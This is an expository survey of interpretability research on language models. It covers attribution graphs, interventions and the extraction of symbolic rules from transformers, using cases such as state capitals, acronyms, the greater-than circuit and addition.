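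The edges change on another prompt. Suppose $s$ has activation 2.0 and reaches $t$ only through one head, and the vectors and $W_{OV}$ multiply out to 0.5. If the head's attention weight is 0.6, the edge is 2.0 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. On a prompt where $s$ is just as active but the attention weight is 0.1, the edge is 0.1. The error terms also change with the prompt, and they can't be predicted from the graph. Features that were off on the first prompt may be active on the new one, and the graph has no nodes for them. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim for connections that are valid on all inputs, and that their graphs are valid only locally.

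### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output through all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $N$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

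If an output node receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q, the method drops the signs and assigns 0.75 of the node's input to P and 0.25 to Q. If half of P's input comes from a word in the prompt and half from an error node, while all of Q's comes from the word, the word's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. The error node's influence is the remaining 0.375. This calculation counts a feature that works against the output as much as an equally strong one that supports it.

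Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features. The replacement score is the share of influence that begins at input tokens rather than error nodes, which is 0.625 in this example. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct inputs that are not errors, weighted by the node's influence. The output node (weight 1) and Q (weight 0.25) have no errors among their inputs, while half of P's inputs (weight 0.75) are errors, so completeness is (1 + 0.25 + 0.375) / 2, or about 0.81. Completeness is higher than replacement because an error far back in a path counts against only one step.

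On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph from the 10-million-feature CLT had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length probably accounts for much of the gap in replacement scores, since each extra step can introduce more error. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Over 260 prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change. However, the CLT's shorter paths may skip steps that the original model takes.

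By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues show what different thresholds cost on a prompt about an invented "International Advanced Security Group", counting every pruned node as an error:

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
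|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes is small enough to read at a glance, but it leaves more than 40% of the weighted inputs to its nodes unexplained.

### How the model completes an acronym

Pruned graphs can still have hundreds of nodes, many of which do nearly the same thing. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features are active at "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one unit, called a supernode. They group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. The groupings depend on the prompt, and the same three features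 might need to be separated in a sentence about digital cameras.

The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information about each word to the last position, where this information activates features that promote outputs with D first, A second or G third. These features activate a "say DAG" feature, which raises the score of "DAG". Features for being inside an acronym and for an acronym that has begun with N also raise the score directly.

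"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. Someone reading the rule "write the initials of the remaining words" off this graph would therefore have to supply their own explanation of how the model determines which words remain.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so claims about the original model must be tested on the original. The researchers change a supernode's activations, calculate how this changes the MLP outputs over a range of layers, fix those outputs at the new values, and let the later layers run. Attention stays at its recorded values. In the acronym case, they reversed the sign of every feature's activation in a supernode. As the graph predicts, inhibiting the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and inhibiting either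 "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features. Inhibiting the single "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the output until they raised the strength of the inhibition to five times the feature's original activation.

Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed, because with attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one follows from the same vectors that define the edge. As Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, the real test is of indirect effects, such as whether inhibiting "Digital" lowers the score of "DAG" through the features in between. They also chose, for each supernode, the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. The results therefore support the direction of the effects in the graph better than their size.

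### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and the two groups together activate "say Austin". The shortcut consists of direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

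The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

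The researchers also ran a more demanding test, in which they swapped one state for another. If the answer depends on an intermediate step that represents the state, substituting another state at that step should produce the other state's capital. They identified a group of "California" features from a second prompt that had "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". On the original Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the computation could explain a successful inhibition test, but it would be very unlikely to produce the correct capital of a different state.

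Swaps also worked with places that are not US states, although the features for some of these places needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that those features fit less naturally into the circuit. The swaps support a small rule for this sentence frame: find the place that contains the city, then name its capital. They don't show how often the model uses the shortcut instead, or whether it would use the same features if the question were worded differently. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in the state, so it might well be inactive in a question about Texan rivers.

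### How often the graphs are informative

The published examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The quarter is an informal estimate by the method's developers and depends on what they found satisfying. They offer the graphs as hypotheses to be tested by intervention.

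Error nodes are one cause of failure. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled capitals ("TAhT SEaRChEs"), which the model refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, and the graph can't show what activated the features for refusal. The CLT's training data contained little text of this kind. Graphs are least informative on unusual prompts, which are often the ones a safety researcher would most want explained.

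### Tools for open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outsiders could not check these graphs. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced a public library for producing such graphs on open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built the library with Decode Research. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, hosts an interactive version and has published replications by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

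The circuit-tracer library computes and displays attribution graphs and runs interventions. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists ready-made CLTs for Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, and per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 and for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that the circuit for two-step questions also appears in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, where it looks similar to the one in Claude.

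Training a new CLT has also become easier. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes training one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 across this model and GPT-2, well above those of Anthropic's "telephone" graph. But its CLTs explain only 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, which suggests a larger reconstruction error than the 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't show that these CLTs are better.

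Match rates are just as hard to compare. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a replacement model for the smallest Qwen-3, with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. Anthropic's 50% comes from a different model and from varied text with the easy tokens removed. Mao and colleagues study prompts for a system that stores and retrieves facts about a user. Each prompt ends partway through a fixed output format, and in one task the next token should be one of four commands. Agreement is easier to reach in such a narrow domain, as with the icon images in the CLIP test.

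The same study also shows that a near-perfect match rate on outputs does not guarantee that the traced circuits affect the output more than random features do. Mao and colleagues traced circuits for three operations: extracting a fact, deciding what to do with it, and answering from stored facts. They set the ten most important features of each circuit to zero and compared the drop in the output's probability with the drop from zeroing random features in the same layers. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.26 for deciding, but only 0.004 for extracting and 0.012 for answering, neither distinguishable from zero. At 4 billion parameters, all three differences were large.

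### Planning ahead, from small models to larger ones

Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". When the researchers injected a chosen word at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

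*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looks for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if the model has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" might already be present at "Texas" and later cause the model to produce "Austin", but the model would write "is" anyway, so the second condition is not met.

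The simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an" only because the next noun is "accountant". All five models were usually right when the noun needed "a". When it needed "an", the two smallest models always produced "a", accuracy rose with size among the middle models, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

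In the attribution graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to answer "an" when that was correct. Where a model had wrongly said "a", multiplying the features by five greatly improved its performance, while multiplying random features did not. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they appear to have the beginnings of the mechanism. When the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through the features in between rather than come from the "accountant" feature promoting the token "an" directly.

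On nouns that take "a", the same interventions had almost no effect. The rule "choose the article that fits the coming noun" describes the larger model's outputs well in both cases, but the graphs and interventions support it as the mechanism only for "an". The model seems to produce "a" mostly by default.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Given 985 opening lines, the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a true rhyme. The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and activated those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without this intervention, and asked the model to finish each with the new rhyme. The model succeeded about equally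 often with both, so it had not written the altered lines to lead up to the new rhyme.

Some graphs for the larger models contained features for a specific word that were active shortly before that word. Activating these features in the middle of simple stories sometimes produced whole phrases, such as "in the night", but the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. The circuits for articles and for couplets also differ. The researchers conclude that the models learn to plan task by task, and suggest that a small model first learns to plan where planning most reduces the training loss.

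## Symbolic behavioural rules, and networks that yield them

The choice between "a" and "an" showed that a short rule can fit a model's behaviour well and still be a doubtful account of how the model computes it. To judge such rules, we need to define what counts as a rule and how to score it.

### The parts of a rule and its measures

A symbolic behavioural rule consists of a stated domain of inputs, variables that people can name, and a finite formula that gives the output in terms of those variables. In the acronym example, the domain is multi-word titles followed by an open bracket, the variables are the words' initials, and the formula is to write the initials in order.

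A vague domain can make a rule useless. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) tested two models on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1645 to the year 16", which should continue with a later year. GPT-2 small scored 100% and the much larger Llama-3-8B scored 0%. Llama-3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. It outputs whitespace after "16", presumably because its training data never contained a year split into two two-digit tokens. The domain of a rule about later years must therefore specify how the text splits into tokens as well as its wording.

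Researchers judge a rule by its coverage, fidelity and length. Coverage is the share of the domain to which the rule applies. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule and the model agree, and it should be measured on inputs that weren't used to find the rule. Length is the number of conditions someone has to read. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) uses all three to assess if-then rules for networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. On one set of medical papers, 31 rules agreed with the classifier in 99.9% of cases, while 153 rules from a rival method agreed in 69.7%. Fidelity counts agreement with the classifier even where the classifier is wrong, so a rule that corrected its mistakes would score lower than one that reproduced them.

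Fidelity figures also depend on how many outputs are possible. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers rules from language models fine-tuned to sort texts into two classes. With 16 variables, the rules matched the models on at least 90% of unseen texts in three tasks, while the rules for film reviews needed 32 variables to reach that level. This is a good result for such compact rules, but with two equally common classes, random guessing would match the model about half the time.

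A rule can also reach perfect fidelity by excluding very few outputs. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a set of rules as exhaustive if, for every input, at most one output is compatible with all of them. "The war ends in a later year" is not exhaustive, because for a war that began in 1732 it allows both 1733 and 1798.

A table of sums shows why length matters. Suppose a model adds pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, and someone records its answers to all 10,000 pairs. The table has a clear domain, named variables and a finite form. It covers every input, with perfect fidelity because its entries are the model's own answers. But it is 10,000 lines long, and no unseen inputs remain on which to test it. If one entry were missing, the other 9,999 would not determine it. The formula $a + b$ would, so someone who has checked the formula on 500 pairs also has a prediction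 for the other 9,500. If the model got 200 sums wrong, the formula's fidelity would be 98% and the table's would still be 100%, so fidelity alone would favour the table even though it only lists the behaviour.

A rule with high fidelity fits the model's outputs, but the model may not implement it. The model implements the rule only if its internal steps correspond to the rule's steps when researchers intervene on them. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this requirement. An attribution graph supports an explanation of the model's behaviour on one prompt, and that explanation can be correct even if no general rule is true of the model.

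In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict rows of binary cells. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of cells among it and its two neighbours are 1, a function known as XOR. The models never received the correct output for one of the eight possible patterns, yet some of them recovered it from its effects on later rows. In two models that always got the withheld pattern right, a formula fitted to the outputs had the structure of XOR. Gray concludes that these models compute XOR, but does not claim to have found the only circuit that could do so.

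### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. The one-line behavioural rule is that, after a start year 17YY, the completion is a two-digit number greater than YY. Researchers have studied the circuit behind this behaviour at several levels of detail, so we can compare the circuit with the rule.

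*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) was the first study. It used 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", centuries from 11 to 17, and start years from 02 to 98. It left out years that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, such as 1700, because the token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text. Across 10,000 sentences, the total probability of all later years exceeded that of the start year and all earlier years by an average of 81.7 percentage points. If nearly all the probability fell on two-digit years, this would mean about 91% on valid endings and 9% on invalid ones. Among valid endings, probabilities drop for years more than 15 to 20 after the start year, a pattern the one-line rule leaves out.

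The circuit was found by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's input but lets the change affect the output only along a chosen route. The replacement inputs were the same sentences with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. If the original start year ended in 32, a component that normally raises the logits of years after 32 then raises those of years after 01, and the resulting error shows how much the component contributes.

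The circuit consists of seven attention heads and the last four MLPs (8 to 11, counting from zero). The heads attend to the last two digits of the start year, YY, and copy them to the end of the sentence. There, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years greater than YY, and MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the first 50 years after YY.

Hanna and colleagues then gave the original sentences to the paths in the circuit and the 01 sentences to the rest of the model. The model's score was 72.7%, nearly nine-tenths of its normal value. When they swapped the inputs, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on invalid years than on valid ones. The circuit is therefore necessary and mostly sufficient on this domain. They place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical competence.

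Dunefsky and colleagues later analysed MLP 10 with a transcoder. They ran GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" for each YY from 00 to 99, and looked for the transcoder features whose activations varied most across the prompts. The top three features each respond to a range of start years, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones.

These features' strongest connections through head 1 of layer 9 lead back to layer-0 features for two-digit numbers. This was true both on the prompts and in the virtual weights alone, which do not depend on the choice of prompts. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

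Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the features with MLP 10's own neurons. They ranked both by how much they varied across the prompts, kept the top $k$, set the rest to zero, and measured the same probability difference as Hanna and colleagues. The features did better with fewer than 24 units, but adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. This feature raises the logits of all two-digit years about equally, which the researchers suggest may explain the drop. That explanation looks incomplete, because an equal boost leaves the odds between years unchanged. The feature may lower performance indirectly, through MLP 11 or the final rescaling of the residual stream.

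A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to recover as much. The transcoder never recovered all of the performance, so its features are a compact but incomplete description of what MLP 10 does on this task.

The rule sets an exact cutoff for every start year in its domain, but the list of features doesn't guarantee one. A feature that responded equally to all start years from 30 to 39 could not alone place the cutoff at 32 on one prompt and at 37 on another. The cutoff must come from several overlapping features or from differences in how strongly they activate. Dunefsky and colleagues offer their account only as an approximation. Deriving the rule from the features would require showing that together they put the cutoff in the right place for every start year.

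The circuit contains much that the rule leaves out. It shows how the start year reaches the end of the sentence and which layers make the comparison, and the behaviour of MLP 11 helps explain why the model avoids predicting very long wars. Unlike the rule, the circuit also lets a researcher predict what will happen if a head's input is changed.

Since the rule concerns only outputs, it can hold for models with different circuits. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that in three models of the 1-billion-parameter class, 97% to 98% of completions were later than the start year. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) examines DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2. The study assigns six attention heads to GPT-2's greater-than circuit. Four of them, including all that make the comparison, are in layers that DistilGPT-2 lacks. DistilGPT-2 still kept 87.7%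 of GPT-2's performance, so it must make the comparison another way.

Circuitry can also serve a wider domain than the one in which researchers found it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares the parts of GPT-2 small that matter for 12 tasks and finds that the greater-than tasks for years and for prices have nearly the same internal structure. This suggests that a broader rule about numbers might hold, but a researcher would have to define its domain and measure its fidelity there.

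### Decompiling small transformers into programs

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) notes that the classic methods trained a network first and then approximated it with a rule, so the rule did not fully match the network. The paper instead restricts its networks so that their weights translate exactly into a logical formula. Recent work on transformers has tried both approaches, extracting programs from ordinary transformers and building transformers that are easier to read.

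RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A "select" operation determines which positions each position attends to, like the QK part of an attention head. An "aggregate" operation then averages a variable over those positions. Element-wise operations apply a function to each position separately, as an MLP does. A RASP program can describe an algorithm for inputs of any length, whereas a circuit usually describes how the model handles inputs of one length and one sentence template.

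Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, convert a trained transformer into such a program. They begin with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself, and create a new variable for every route that information can take through the residual stream. If fixed linear steps can replace the layer normalisations, the resulting program has exactly the same outputs as the transformer. However, it is unreadable because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then prune everything with little causal effect on the outputs and try to replace the remaining learned matrices with simple operations such as "the key equals the query".

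For a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the exact translation had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced it to three. The short program weights every position equally to get each character's share of the string, and uses these shares as the output scores. For "abbab", the shares are 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for "b", so the program outputs "b". For a one-layer model trained on the same task, the translation went from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program.

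Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program made the same top prediction as the model at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them for length generalisation, meaning whether they still worked on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. On eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, they obtained models that generalised and could decompile them. On three other algorithmic tasks, no model generalised and decompilation failed. They also trained models on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Models for 14 languages generalised, and decompilation succeeded for 9 of these but failed for all three languages whose models did not generalise.

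This pattern supports an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. The evidence is an association across a few dozen small models, and a failed decompilation doesn't prove that a model lacks a short program. For example, the method worked on models for strings of nested brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but failed at depth 3 because it could not make the layer normalisation linear. It seems unlikely that only the depth-3 model lacks a short program.

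The program for depth 4 comes close to a complete behavioural rule. Write $a$, $b$ and $s$ for the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the text so far. The model allows

- another opening bracket if $a - b < 4s$,
- a closing bracket if $a > b$,
- the end of the string if $a = b$.

After a start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.25$ and $s = 0.25$. The model then allows either kind of bracket but not the end of the string. Because the start marker occurs only once, comparing the other shares with its share recovers counts from averages and makes the rule independent of length. The researchers still used their own judgement to infer the thresholds from a learned function's behaviour on sample inputs.

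The extracted program differs most clearly from a circuit when the task is to copy a string in which every token is different. The program works like an induction head: it finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and continues from there. Because that occurrence could be anywhere in the input, a circuit built from connections between positions would need a link from every position to the output, while the program needs only one general operation.

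The method applies to GPT-2-style models, which learn a separate vector for each position. Most modern language models encode position differently. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably can't be written as a simple program, though it may contain short sub-programs for particular tasks.

### A transformer designed for extraction

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the architecture. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its output to the list instead of adding it to a shared vector. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP typically takes two numbers as input. A component can blend several possible inputs at the start of training, but it gradually narrows to one.

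These restrictions make extraction much easier. The researchers test whether each attention head attends a fixed number of positions back or finds the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. They then start from the network's output and substitute these formulas until only the original inputs remain.

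In one task, the network had to output 1 if exactly one of the current bit $a$ and the previous bit $b$ was 1. The extracted program computed

$$v = 3.57\,(b - 0.41)(a - 0.41) - 0.61, \qquad y = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,a + 0.17\,b$$

Multiplying this out and rounding the coefficients gives $y = a + b - 2ab$, which is correct for all four pairs of bits. The raw program was already finite and exact enough to use, but the short formula lets a person recognise the rule.

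The extracted programs solved 20 of 24 whole-number tasks perfectly, compared with 21 for an earlier method designed for recurrent networks. Their accuracies on the other four were 0.99, 0.98, 0.67 and 0.02. Accuracy was measured against the correct answers, not the networks' outputs, so a low score could reflect either poor training or poor extraction. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. Unlike the earlier method, theirs also handled five tasks with continuous values.

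Another experiment shows why a formula can fit a network's outputs without being the one the network uses. On a task that simulates a spring, the model usually learned $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is the current input and $y_t$ is the position at time $t$. When the researchers hid the two most recent positions, the model learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$. Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so they agree on all valid sequences. Fidelity on such data therefore can't show which formula a network uses, even though the two networks read different values.

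### A general rule for remapping tokens

Ordinary transformers can also learn rules that apply to new functions. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a small transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers. Each prompt assigns colours to symbols and defines functions by example. One prompt might specify that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "B S D" produces "pink blue pink". Here the function S outputs the colours of the third, first and third symbols, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue".

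The model answered 94% of 2,000 new problems correctly. Tang and colleagues found that its attention heads carry out three steps:

1. Unbind: replace the colours in the example with the positions they came from, here third, first, third.
2. Rebind: assign the new symbols to these positions, with A first and B third.
3. Produce: output the new colours in the order given by the positions.

This one rule covers a whole family of functions. The model doesn't appear to represent each function separately, since probes trained to identify the function from the model's internal states performed no better than chance.

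To test the account, the researchers swapped the position information of the two symbols in the question. As predicted, the main output head switched its attention from the correct colour to the other one, while randomly shuffling the positions had no such systematic effect. But the model's accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads perform similar functions and were not fully affected by the swap. The test supports the mechanism in the main circuit, which accounts for only part of the output.

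The three steps always give the correct answer, so they match the model on the 94% of problems it gets right but don't explain its errors. A rule for this model also has to specify the position of the function symbol, because performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the symbol from second to first ("S A B" instead of "A S B"). They found a similar circuit in a somewhat larger model that handled up to five arguments.

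### Training most of the weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came closer to ordinary language modelling in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its loss below a target, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on its training data. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

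The behavioural rule is to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that implements this rule has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 edges, each a single nonzero weight. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. The first indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model outputs. A person can check each of these steps.

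Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. This differs slightly from the obvious rule of writing one after a flat list and two after a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets. The same two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so it writes only one.

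Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict errors that the obvious rule does not predict. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the model closed it with only one. Here the circuit led to a more accurate behavioural rule, which they tested on new inputs. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The decompiled program for nested brackets avoids this weakness because it compares each average with the share of the start marker.

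Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models, though more readable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and found it difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in these models, many circuits remain hard to read. The researchers interpreted only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so finding the circuit without knowing the task would probably be difficult.

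*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, which is far less common in dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to apply their findings to dense models by training a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in related ways, but it doesn't give a complete circuit for the dense model.

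### When rules come out

In all these cases, the models were small and the tasks were narrow. Zhang et al. and Gao et al. also changed the model or its training to make it more readable. Huang et al. and Tang et al. used ordinary transformers, but trained them on synthetic problems with little else to learn. GPT-2 small is the only general language model among the main examples, and its greater-than circuit gives only an approximate account of the rule.

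The researchers also usually knew a short, correct rule for the task before they examined the network. A model that sorts lists correctly must fit the rule for sorting, so high fidelity to that rule is expected. Extraction adds evidence about how the model does the task and, as with the brackets, about where the expected rule fails. Nobody knows a short rule for most of what a language model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

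## Many heuristics in place of one procedure: how models add

Language models add small numbers well. Researchers have found that general-purpose models do this with many partial rules running side by side, rather than with the exact procedure taught at school (add the last digits, carry if necessary, then add the next digits). Each of these heuristics narrows down the answer, but none determines it alone.

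### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". The domain is small enough to describe each feature completely, so they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near a certain value appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as regularly spaced points.

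In the attribution graph, information about the two numbers passes through three kinds of features. The first kind responds to one of the numbers. Lookup-table features respond to a combination of the two, and sum features respond to a property of the result. Two main paths run in parallel:

| Features for | Last-digit path | Rough-size path |
|---|---|---|
| one number | ends in 9 | near 57 |
| a combination | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | near 36 plus near 60 |
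| the sum | ends in 5 | near 92 |

The rough path's estimate of 92 is off by three, but 95 is still the closest number ending in 5, since the next candidates are 85 and 105. A third path has intermediate precision. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

### Why there is a lookup step

The model can't go straight from the two numbers to a feature for their sum. Attention heads copy information about each number to the equals sign. If the attention weights stay about the same from one sum to the next, the input to a feature there is one contribution from the first number, $p$, plus one from the second, $q$, plus a constant:

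$$h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c$$

The feature is active when $h$ is positive. Now take any two sums, $x+y$ and $z+w$, and exchange their second numbers. The total input stays the same, because the same contributions appear on both sides:

$$h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)$$

If the feature is active on $x+y$ and on $z+w$, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active on $x+w$ or $z+y$. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. A feature for "the sum is 5" would be active on 1+4 and 2+3, so it would also have to be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

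A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint. Let $p$ be 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, let $q$ be 1 if the second ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be −1.5. The input is then 0.5 when both conditions hold and negative otherwise. A later feature can take input from all the lookup features that lead to the same result. For a sum ending in 5, there are ten pairs of last digits, from 0+5 to 9+6. The virtual weights are consistent with this account, since features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8.

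### What happens when researchers suppress a digit

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for either number's last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path but left "near 92" mostly intact. Reversing the features for either number's rough size suppressed "near 92" without affecting the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate.

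The effects on the answer are harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" reversed, the model confidently answered 98. With "ends in 9" reversed, it answered 91. A formula for the last digit that counts the 9 twice when the 6 is gone would explain the first answer, since 9 + 9 = 18, but the same formula would give 92 in the second case, since 6 + 6 = 12. The researchers warn against reading much into such numerology.

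Nothing in the graph would make the 9 count twice. If a suppressed digit counted as zero, the answers would be 99 and 96, both wrong. An arrow from one feature to another doesn't make the first a variable in a formula. Reversing a feature also gives it a negative value, which it never has in normal use. The answer then depends on everything else that promotes a particular last digit, including contributions that the simplified diagram omits. The graph was enough to predict correctly which parts of the computation would change, but not what the resulting number would be.

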